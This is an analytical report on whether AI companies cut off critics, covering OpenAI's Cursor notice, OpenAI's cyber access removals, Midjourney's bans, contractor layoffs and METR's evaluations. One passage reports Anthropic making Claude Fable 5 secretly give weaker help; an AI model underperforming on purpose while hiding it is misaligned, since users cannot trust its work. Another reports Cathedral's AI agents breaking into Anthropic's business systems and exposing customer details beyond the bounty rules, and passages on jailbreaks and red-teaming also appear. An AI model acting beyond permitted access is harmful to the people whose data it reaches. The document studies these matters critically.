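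Rivals are also a poor comparison for most critics. An academic who compares Claude with GPT-5 may run the same tests as OpenAI's engineers, but has no competing product to improve. Anthropic's decision to cut off OpenAI therefore doesn't show that it would normally cut off the academic. If it did, the clause on competing products would be a much less believable explanation than it was in OpenAI's case.

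### Whether OpenAI kept access for evaluation

When Anthropic cut OpenAI off, it said it would continue to allow API access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. Crouse wrote that this commitment covered OpenAI specifically, while The Decoder wrote that Anthropic had not clarified whether OpenAI would still qualify.

On 27 August 2025, less than four weeks after the cutoff, the two companies published the results of safety tests of each other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, and both companies relaxed some of their safeguards for the tests. The tests took place before the cutoff, so they do not prove that Anthropic kept its promise. *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study* (Gülen, 2025) reported that Anthropic ended access for a separate OpenAI team after the research. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said that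 the two events were unrelated. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude, which shows goodwill but does not show what the company decided.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark OpenAI published that autumn, is better evidence. It tested how well AI models perform professional work from 44 occupations. The models included Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released on 5 August, four days after news of the cutoff. OpenAI could therefore still test new Claude models, and it reported that Opus 4.1 did better than OpenAI's own models. But OpenAI might have used Anthropic's consumer app or a cloud company that resells Claude, so the results don't establish that Anthropic had left the API open to OpenAI's evaluators.

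Fortune's March article also says that the two companies had at times evaluated each other's models before release. It gives no dates, and the 2025 exercise used models that were already public, so the article may describe other tests or may be imprecise. The evidence suggests that OpenAI kept some way to evaluate Claude, but doesn't show whether Anthropic provided it.

### Can a competition clause suppress unfavourable comparisons?

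A rule against competitive use can also limit criticism. Rivals have the money, skill and motive to find faults that a developer's own tests missed. They also have a motive to choose tests that favour their own models, but customers can take that into account if the results are public. Some software licences forbid customers to publish benchmark results without permission. Anthropic's clause on competing products doesn't mention publication, but a rival that loses access may be unable to run the comparison at all.

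The exception for benchmarking and safety evaluation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because someone at Anthropic has to decide what qualifies. OpenAI's tests show how hard that can be. A prompt about self-harm might be part of a safety evaluation or help engineers tune GPT-5's answers, and it might well do both. Anthropic could therefore approve evaluators who tend to praise Claude and refuse those who don't, while citing the same clause every time.

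The joint evaluation is some evidence that Anthropic was not doing this. Several of OpenAI's results were unflattering to Claude. In tests of hallucination, meaning confident false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. They were also generally easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, although they did very well at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more readily than o3 and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

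Anthropic may already have known some of OpenAI's results when it cut off the other team. If it had wanted to punish OpenAI for them, it would have been strange to go ahead with joint publication. But Anthropic had agreed to the exercise and had its own findings about OpenAI's models to publish in return, so its conduct doesn't show how it would treat a rival that published a damaging comparison without its agreement.

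Records of the exceptions Anthropic granted and refused would be more informative, but none are public. If rivals lost access after publishing unfavourable results, while others who used Claude in the same way kept theirs, that would be good evidence of selective enforcement.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would end its contract to supply models to Cursor, whose new owner, SpaceX, was one of OpenAI's fiercest critics. SpaceX had absorbed xAI in February and agreed in June to buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in stock. It completed the purchase on 14 August, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

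OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) set out the terms and reasons for ending its supply of models to Cursor. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI proposed to end supply on 12 November, which it said gave the longest notice the contract allowed. Until then, Cursor would keep its existing models but would not get new ones such as Astra, which OpenAI was about to release.

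OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, citing two episodes involving Musk's companies. It alleged that after Musk bought Twitter (now X, and part of SpaceX), the company broke a contract with OpenAI. It also said Musk had admitted under oath earlier in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of any breach, and it praised Cursor's team, which it had worked with for nearly four years.

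Musk replied on X, "I couldn't care less," and called Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, "untrustworthy" (Shah and Kalia, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*). Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory. He said the two companies were talking and, in a statement quoted by tbreak, that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". Cursor said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5 per cent of its user traffic. Within hours Anthropic, which by then had a partnership with SpaceX, said it would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

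The shutoff never took place. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived on 12 November, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. The deal kept OpenAI's models in the editor and expanded access to Astra, as *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (Reuters, 2026) confirmed. OpenAI said the agreement also strengthened protections around how customers could use its models and their outputs.

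### Separating hostility from contract risk

One could easily argue that OpenAI's motive was hostile. Musk had spent years attacking OpenAI's leaders and had taken the company to trial that spring. OpenAI then moved to end a long and apparently satisfactory partnership because of who had bought the partner, and it named Musk in its explanation.

OpenAI's own account is also strong. Suppliers often reserve the right to cancel when a customer changes hands, because the new owner may be less reliable. A sworn admission that one of the new owner's companies had already broken the supplier's terms is a specific reason for concern, and outsiders can check it against the trial record. OpenAI would have had that reason even if Musk had never criticized it.

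Competition is a third possible motive. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, argued that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Cursor had also begun to offer a Grok model it had developed with Musk's AI business. OpenAI didn't give competition as a reason, but the Windsurf case suggests that competition alone might have been enough to prompt the withdrawal. Anthropic restricted Windsurf over a possible sale to a rival without alleging that the rival had broken any contract.

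The notice would be retaliation if OpenAI sent it to punish Musk for saying that the company had betrayed its charitable mission, but not if OpenAI sent it because broken contracts had made it distrust him, even if its managers also disliked him. These motives can be hard to separate, because Musk's accusations may have made the managers quicker to expect another breach. His criticism would then have contributed to the cancellation, but would not necessarily have been a but-for cause, since the admission about xAI might have been enough to lead OpenAI to cancel.

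The timing is weak evidence of which motive OpenAI had, because it had only a limited period to cancel after the sale and was likely to act soon regardless. The best comparison would be with another buyer that had not criticised OpenAI but whose companies had broken OpenAI's terms, and no such case is known.

The terms of the measure count slightly in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI gave about 11 weeks' notice, and programmers could have kept using its models in Cursor afterwards by supplying their own API keys and paying standard prices. A company that mainly wanted to hurt Musk might have tried to block that access too. But refusing to supply new models was a serious penalty for an editor that competes by offering the latest ones, and letting programmers use their own keys also protected OpenAI's sales.

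OpenAI's later conduct is more useful evidence. It restored the partnership once it had stronger contractual protections, even though Musk had not withdrawn his accusations and had repeated them after the notice. That is what one would expect if OpenAI's concern was contract risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a supplier worried about contract risk would reach a new deal within about three months in 60 per cent of cases, and one that wanted to punish a critic would do so in 20 per cent. The reversal would then be a third as likely under retaliation, so it would cut the odds of retaliation to a third of what they were before.

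The reversal is much less useful for telling whether OpenAI gave notice because of contract risk or as ordinary bargaining. OpenAI may have acted partly to get better terms, and a supplier with either motive would have made a deal. OpenAI has not published the new protections in detail, so outsiders can't judge how well they address the breaches it complained of.

### When antitrust law limits a refusal to deal

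US law generally lets a company choose its customers, so it can usually cut off a rival purely to gain an advantage. The main exception is section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids a company to obtain or keep a monopoly by improper means. It applies only to a company that has monopoly power or is dangerously close to getting it.

The leading case in which a refusal to deal broke this rule is *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, had sold a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth for years. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full retail price. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because the evidence supported a finding that it had given up immediate sales and customers' goodwill to weaken a smaller competitor.

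The Court read that decision narrowly in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). It rejected a claim that Verizon had violated the Sherman Act by giving rival phone companies poor access to its network, and placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. The ski company had ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement with its rival and refused to sell it lift tickets even at the retail price, whereas Verizon had shared its network only because a telecommunications statute required it to.

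OpenAI's notice to Cursor resembled *Aspen Skiing* in that it would have ended nearly four years of voluntary business. But OpenAI was willing to sell to Cursor's users at its standard API prices. Proving that OpenAI had a monopoly would also be difficult, because Cursor offered models from Anthropic, Google and xAI, and OpenAI's models accounted for about a twentieth of Cursor's traffic. If OpenAI had sued Anthropic in 2025, it would have had similar difficulty proving that Anthropic had a monopoly, because OpenAI was itself one of the largest suppliers of AI models.

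European rules on switching between cloud providers would not have helped Cursor either. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) pointed out that the rules protect customers who want to leave a provider, not those a provider drops.

Antitrust law is concerned with harm to competition, so it treats motives differently from retaliation law. An email that said "cut them off before they catch up with us" would be evidence against retaliation, but it could help a rival's antitrust claim if the company had monopoly power. An email that said "cut them off because of that article" would be strong evidence of retaliation. It would do little to support an antitrust claim unless the cutoff also harmed competition, which is unlikely when the critic is a journalist or an academic.

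## Researchers who lost access to models

On 19 August 2026, security researchers began reporting that they had lost access to OpenAI models with fewer safeguards. They had belonged to Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for people who use AI to find and fix security flaws. Several received no warning, and some could not get back in when they reapplied. Competition is an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI set up the programme for people like them.

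### OpenAI's cyber programme

OpenAI launched the programme in February 2026. The company trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and uses automated monitors to look for suspicious activity. OpenAI acknowledged in *Trusted Access for Cyber* that these measures could also affect legitimate security work. Programme members verify their identity and in return meet fewer refusals.

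In August OpenAI split the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Daybreak Blue gave members the GPT-5.6 Sol model without its system-level cyber guardrails, while Daybreak Red offered a specialised model for more advanced research. Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed its next model, Astra, because it showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests. OpenAI therefore had an obvious security reason to care who was in the programme.

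The people who lost access in August were individual members of Daybreak Blue. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one said they had passed verification on 11 August, another said they had used the programme for more than a month, and a third said they had lost access after one day. OpenAI's website now invited them to start verification as if they had never been approved.

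A notice in the thread, apparently from OpenAI staff, blamed a "technical issue" that had affected a limited set of users, and asked them to verify again. OpenAI said on its help page that it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts, and it apologised for the error. The notice reads as though the fault itself had cut people off, while the help page implies that OpenAI removed their access on purpose, perhaps because the fault had let some accounts through without proper checks. These explanations are compatible, so the difference between them is weak evidence of a pretext.

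Nobody in the thread mentioned having criticised OpenAI before losing access or suggested that the company was punishing them. One user thought that so many people losing access at once pointed to a technical fault rather than a decision about individuals. OpenAI has not published a list of the affected accounts, so a critic could have been among them. But a removal that affected many people at once, with no known connection to criticism, looks much more like the fault OpenAI described than like retaliation.

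Regaining access was harder than the notice suggested. Several users said the new verification failed or would not start, and one reported being locked out after three failed attempts. The user who had been a member for more than a month gave a fuller account in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). Support staff confirmed that the technical issue had caused the loss and told the user to reapply. OpenAI's system then found the user ineligible, and support staff said they could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result. No one in either thread reported regaining access, although people who did would have had little reason to return and report it.

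### How retaliation could hide in a mass removal

A company could use a genuine fault as cover for removing a critic. To detect this, an observer would need to know how many critics were in the programme and how many of them lost access.

Suppose a programme has 1,000 members, including 10 critics, and a fault removes 200 people at random. About two critics should lose access. If eight did, chance would be a poor explanation, because a random fault would remove eight or more critics less than once in 10,000 times. But faults aren't always random. This one might have affected only people who joined in a particular week, and most of the critics might have joined that week after a conference.

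The reapplications deserve closer attention than the original removals because they gave OpenAI a fresh chance to refuse someone. OpenAI warned on its help page that it would review them under its current requirements and did not guarantee approval. In August it also said there that the programme did not support appeals and that support staff could not explain particular results. The lack of reasons is not suspicious in itself, because it affected everyone who failed verification. If OpenAI readmitted most people but refused critics with similar qualifications, that would be good evidence of retaliation, but there is no public record of whom it readmitted.

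People also lost access for ordinary reasons. In July, one user wrote in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* that OpenAI had removed them when their paid subscription lapsed, and that they failed verification after subscribing again. Mitchell (2026) reported in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* that individual members would return to standard access unless they set up a physical security key by 1 September, a deadline OpenAI later moved to 1 October. Outside the programme, a fault in June led OpenAI to suspend some accounts incorrectly. It restored them the same day, according to status notices reproduced in IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

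A critic who loses access has several innocent explanations to rule out. The simplest check is whether other people lost access on the same day. If they did, the timing of the critic's report is very weak evidence of retaliation, because a fault or deadline determined when access ended.

### Midjourney's bans and the safe-harbour proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, argued that AI companies' terms of service and enforcement practices discouraged independent safety testing, and called for better protection for researchers against losing their accounts. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses, so researchers who do it can easily trigger automatic account suspensions.

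One of the best-known examples involved Reid Southen, a film concept artist who showed in late 2023 that Midjourney's image generator could produce near copies of frames from well-known films. Marcus and Southen wrote in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024) that Midjourney banned Southen after he reported his first results. Midjourney also banned the new accounts he opened to continue the work. The company added a warning to its terms that people who used the service to try to violate intellectual property rights could face legal action or a permanent ban.

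This is much stronger evidence of retaliation than the OpenAI removals. Midjourney acted against a particular person soon after he published embarrassing results, and it had a reason to discourage similar tests because artists were already suing it over copyright. The new warning also suggests that its earlier terms did not clearly cover what Southen was doing.

Midjourney could reply that it banned Southen when it did because his posts showed him misusing the service to generate other companies' characters. The later bans are even weaker evidence of retaliation, because companies commonly close accounts that people open to get around an earlier ban. The best test would be whether Midjourney knowingly let other customers make pictures of famous characters. Without that information, its motive remains unproven.

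Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue people for good-faith safety research that followed established rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect such researchers from losing their accounts. Companies can't easily tell a researcher from someone pretending to be one, so they suggested that independent bodies, such as universities, could vet researchers in advance. Another option was a transparent process for appealing account suspensions. More than 100 researchers and other experts signed an open letter supporting the proposal when it was published in March 2024.

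A safe harbour could protect people who want to misuse a model. Vetting reduces that risk, but it matters who does it. OpenAI's cyber programme vets researchers in advance, as the proposal recommended, but OpenAI makes the decisions itself, and the members who lost access in August 2026 had no independent body to turn to.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a partial version of the safe harbour. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing their most advanced models or publishing the results. To qualify, evaluators must meet conditions such as handling user data properly and following the company's procedure for disclosing flaws. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Signatories must give an adequate number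 of evaluators free access, but the companies choose the evaluators using their own published criteria. A researcher with an ordinary paid account may therefore have much less protection than an evaluator the company selected.

### Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

A company can also reduce what a user gets from a model without closing the account. Anthropic did this to a whole class of users when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It disclosed in the model's system card, a 319-page document on the model's abilities and safety, that Fable would deliberately give weaker help with developing frontier language models. Willison (2026) quoted the passage, whose examples included building systems to train a model across many computers and designing specialised AI chips.

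Fable's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology openly sent the user to a less powerful model. Under the new limits, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would reduce the quality of the answer without telling the user. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the methods included steering (altering the model's internal processing as it answers) and modifying the user's query. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

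Anthropic's terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. The company argued that enforcing this through the model would avoid helping the people most willing to break the terms. Secrecy also had a practical advantage, because a rule-breaker who sees a refusal can reword the request and try again. But secrecy affected people who had broken no rule too, since a researcher whose request the filter flagged by mistake might conclude that an idea had failed when Anthropic had weakened Claude's help.

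Protests began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that they came from open-source researchers who already disliked Anthropic's closed approach and from AI safety experts who usually sided with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was a cover for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led a research project at Anthropic, objected that it would hold back AI work on diseases such as cancer.

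The next day, Anthropic told WIRED that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limits visible, according to a statement that Willison reproduced. Flagged requests would go openly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Silicon Canals reported that software using the API would receive an explicit reason for a refusal. On 11 June, Anthropic noted in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) that the previous version had described the initial safeguards.

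The change left the limits in place. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals entirely, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* also noted a remaining point of contention. Anthropic said the restriction covered data pipelines for the largest language models and certain low-level programming for non-standard chips, and presented it as a way to stop foreign adversaries from using Fable to speed up their own models. Mowshowitz accepted that the motive might be partly competitive, but thought Anthropic had a legitimate reason either way.

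There is little sign that Anthropic was punishing critics. It announced the policy before the protests, and the filter acted on the content of requests. Some existing critics were more likely than most users to trigger the filter because they worked on open models, but it would have treated a supporter of Anthropic doing the same work the same way.

### Detecting a hidden reduction in access

The Fable limits show that a company can degrade a service selectively without the user noticing. A company that wanted to punish a critic could do the same to one account. There is no evidence that Anthropic or any other AI company has done so, but a critic with that suspicion would have trouble proving it.

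One way to check whether a critic has been given a degraded model would be to run the same tasks from the critic's account and from the account of someone who had never criticised the company. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single bad answer would prove nothing. If the normal model completes 80 per cent of the tasks and the degraded one 65 per cent, a simple comparison would need about 140 tasks on each account to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. If the degraded model completes 75 per cent, the comparison would need about 1,100 tasks on each account.

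A clear difference between the critic's account and the comparison account would still not prove retaliation. The company might be testing two versions of a model on different customers, or an automated filter might have flagged the critic's account because of earlier red teaming. The comparison account should therefore have a similar history of requests. Such a volunteer may be hard to find, since many people who test a model's safeguards also publish what they find.

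Even a visible limit can confuse an evaluator. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* described how Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, automatically sent flagged prompts to Opus 4.8. The tool recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Evaluators who overlooked the log could have attributed the older model's answers to Fable and published misleadingly low scores.

A few days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic took it and the related Mythos 5 offline to comply with a US government directive that blocked their use by foreign nationals, as Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported. Fable's critics lost access along with every other user, and the government's order explains why. Lambert's account alone would show only public criticism of Anthropic followed within days by a complete loss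 of access to Fable.

### Cathedral and the limits of permitted testing

Security researchers sometimes prove a flaw by breaking into a system, and the company may then regard the break-in as misconduct. In October 2026 researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), they said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages.

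Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents had not reached its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws if they stay within set limits. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

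The accusation could damage a security firm's reputation, but a company is also entitled to dispute a public account of its security. If Anthropic were to ban or sue Cathedral, the intrusion would be a strong reason unrelated to criticism. Companies set limits on testing partly to protect customers, and this test exposed customer details.

Cathedral's strongest argument would be that a company embarrassed by a serious flaw has a strong incentive to look for a broken rule. Bug-bounty rules can be vague about where permitted testing ends, especially when a flaw in a supplier's software gives access to the company's own systems. The most useful comparison would be with a researcher who had gone equally far into Anthropic's systems but reported the flaw privately. If Anthropic had thanked and paid that person, its objection to Cathedral would look more like a response to the publicity.

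### Has a company openly revoked access for criticism?

In the cases described here, no company gave criticism as the reason researchers lost access. OpenAI blamed a fault in its verification process, and Anthropic cited its terms and then the government's directive. In 2021, Facebook cited privacy when it closed the accounts of researchers studying its political advertising.

Midjourney's ban of Southen looks most like retaliation, because it singled out a person who had just published damaging results. But the timing and the change to the terms are circumstantial evidence, and Midjourney could have objected to the images without minding the criticism. US law would generally have allowed it to ban a customer openly for criticising it, so legal risk alone doesn't explain the lack of an admission. Avoiding bad publicity would be reason enough to give another explanation.

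## Contracts that ended or were not renewed

Midjourney had to act on a particular day to ban Southen, whereas a company can simply let a contract run out. The company usually owes the contractor no explanation, and there may be no record of why the work stopped. The reason could be automation, a new manager or a budget cut.

Non-renewal is also common, which limits its value as evidence of motive. Suppose a company lets 30 per cent of its contracts lapse in an ordinary year. If it wanted to punish a critic, it would almost certainly let that critic's contract lapse. A wish to punish therefore makes a lapse only about three times as likely. If the company normally let only 5 per cent lapse, it would make a lapse about 20 times as likely. Outsiders seldom know which rate is closer to the company's own.

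AI companies also get much of their data work through suppliers, which employ the people who complain. An AI company might cut its order for commercial reasons, and the supplier might then use the cut as a pretext to dismiss workers who complained. Or the AI company might drop the supplier because of what a few workers said. In both cases, two decisions need explaining, and each company can blame the other.

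### GlobalLogic's raters

In August 2025, the Hitachi-owned outsourcing firm GlobalLogic and its subcontractors laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products. The workers were "super raters", many with advanced degrees, who judged and rewrote answers from the Gemini chatbot and from AI Overviews, the summaries in Google's search results. *Google Cuts Over 200 AI Contractors Amid Project Ramp-Down* (Sharma, 2025) reported at least two rounds of layoffs with very little notice. The layoffs became widely known in September.

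GlobalLogic and some of its raters had been in dispute for months. Raters had begun organising in late 2023, and about 60 eventually joined the effort, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. In February 2025 the Alphabet Workers Union filed a case with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces labour law in most private workplaces. The union alleged that GlobalLogic had illegally restricted raters' discussions of pay and had fired one rater for starting such discussions, Fortune (2025) reported.

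The Nation (2025) reviewed a recording of a staff meeting at which a GlobalLogic manager encouraged raters to keep chatting about films, food and pets, but said that talk about money, days off and benefits was not really "work-appropriate". The next day a rater, Ricardo Levario, filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi. GlobalLogic later dismissed Levario, who told reporters that the stated reason was "violating social spaces policy".

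That reason could help Levario's case. As The Nation explained, an employer that lets staff discuss other non-work subjects must also let them discuss working conditions. If Levario broke the policy by talking about pay, GlobalLogic dismissed Levario for something the law protects. If Levario broke the policy in some other way, the reason may be genuine.

The recording is much weaker evidence about the August layoffs. It shows that one manager wanted to stop conversations about pay, but the layoffs came months later and that manager may not have chosen who lost their jobs. Goreja (2025) reported that many workers linked the cuts to their complaints about pay, job security and conditions, and one described being "just cut off". GlobalLogic attributed the cuts to a project ramp-down. There was also evidence of another commercial reason, as internal documents reviewed by WIRED described efforts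 to automate the rating using data the raters had produced, according to Particle.news' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects*.

Google said its suppliers employ the raters, in a statement for a related Guardian article, which Casilli reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. GlobalLogic declined to comment for that article.

At least two former raters complained to the NLRB that GlobalLogic had dismissed them for organising and speaking up. The NLRB decides such cases using the test from its 1980 decision in *Wright Line*, which closely follows *Mt. Healthy* and includes the same-decision defence. However, the agency's lawyers argue the case for the worker. There is no known public ruling on either complaint.

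A ramp-down could explain why GlobalLogic needed fewer raters, but not how it chose which ones to lay off. If 60 of about 1,800 raters were union members, a layoff of 200 people that ignored membership would remove about seven of them. If it removed 30, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The calculation should compare only people doing the same job, because super raters may have been more likely both to organise and to lose their work. Neither GlobalLogic nor the union has published how many of those laid off were members.

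Other Google contractors have made similar allegations. Fortune (2023) reported that people working on Google Help through the supplier Accenture were trying to unionise in 2023 when more than 70 per cent of their proposed 118-person bargaining unit learned they would lose their jobs. The union filed 12 labour charges against Google and another supplier, Cognizant, between January 2023 and March 2024. Most were still undecided when Democrats on the House Education and Workforce Committee published a letter about them.

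The NLRB later ruled that Google had unlawfully refused to bargain with the union in a dispute involving Accenture staff, according to United Campus Workers of Georgia's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable*. So Google can have legal duties to workers whom a supplier employs, but the ruling did not establish that Google had ended anyone's work as punishment.

### Meta and Sama

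In late February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, working with the Kenya-based journalist Naipanoi Lepapa, published accounts from workers at Sama, a data-labelling firm, who had labelled video from Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses to train Meta's AI models. The workers described seeing people having sex, undressing and using the toilet, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*.

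Meta paused its work with Sama in March, according to Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000* (2026), and then ended the contract. On 16 April, Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi, most of whom had worked on the Meta contract (TechCabal, *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*). The contract ended less than two months after the newspaper reports, according to the BBC, as cited in Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026).

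According to AI Directory's summary, Meta's stated reason was that Sama did not meet its standards. Vallance reports in *Meta and subcontractor dispute layoffs of Kenyan workers* that Meta and Sama disagreed about whether the layoffs were related to the workers' complaints or to ordinary contract changes.

The timing is consistent with retaliation, but Meta had other reasons to drop Sama. The newspaper reports exposed a serious privacy problem in one of Meta's products, and according to HapaKenya (2026), Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed on 31 March that it had opened an investigation on its own initiative. Meta already faced legal trouble over Sama because former content moderators had sued, alleging severe psychological harm. A company in that position might drop the supplier quickly even if it bore the workers no ill will.

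Meta's reason for ending the contract matters. If it learned from the reports that Sama was mishandling private footage, it was responding to the problem. If it was content with Sama's work until the workers described it to journalists, it was responding to their speaking out. The workers may also have broken confidentiality agreements by talking to the press. Meta could then honestly say that Sama had failed to meet its standards, even though the failure was the workers' criticism itself.

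Meta's later handling of the work would help separate these explanations. Ending all human review of such footage would suggest that Meta was trying to fix the privacy problem, while sending the same footage to another supplier under the same safeguards would make privacy a much less convincing explanation. The Next Web also reported that Sama held several contracts with Meta, so it would be useful to know whether Meta kept any that were unrelated to the glasses.

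### What an outside evaluator needs

Some contractors' job is to find fault with the company. METR, a nonprofit, tests how capable and dangerous advanced AI models are. It can test a public model with an ordinary account, but it needs a company's cooperation to assess the company's internal models and practices.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while working through a problem). Developers also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developer then approved what METR could disclose.

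An evaluator therefore depends on the developer for access, for data and for permission to publish. Permission can come with very different conditions:

- In October 2026 Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review entirely. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR's conclusions did not change.
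- Apollo Research, another evaluator, agreed that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* accepts a ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

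Developers have limited financial power over these evaluators. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment for its autumn 2026 assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce is also unpaid. If the arrangement ended, they would mainly lose information, which is a serious loss for an organisation whose influence comes from knowing what happens inside these companies.

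Either side can decline to take part in another assessment. During an assessment, the developer has more control because it approves access requests and often supplies the computers and workspace. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and the board committee if it disagrees about access or redactions, but it did not publish terms on ending the pilot early.

Outside commitments offer an individual evaluator little protection. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company could drop one evaluator and still keep that pledge by hiring another. The EU's code of practice forbids some retaliation against qualifying evaluators, but a company could argue that not inviting someone back is neither a legal nor a technical measure.

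### METR's criticism of Anthropic

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

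The difference between 1.97 and 2 is small, but Anthropic had a policy threshold at about 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluding that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the line in its safety policy. That line is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.

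Anthropic had reasons to dislike this criticism, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and METR was questioning how the company had described an important risk. Anthropic also had a right to redact. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

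But Anthropic's response to METR's evaluation does not look like punishment. The company let METR publish its main conclusions, including the unfavourable ones. In response, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of them and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, Brinsa reported. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its acceleration threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

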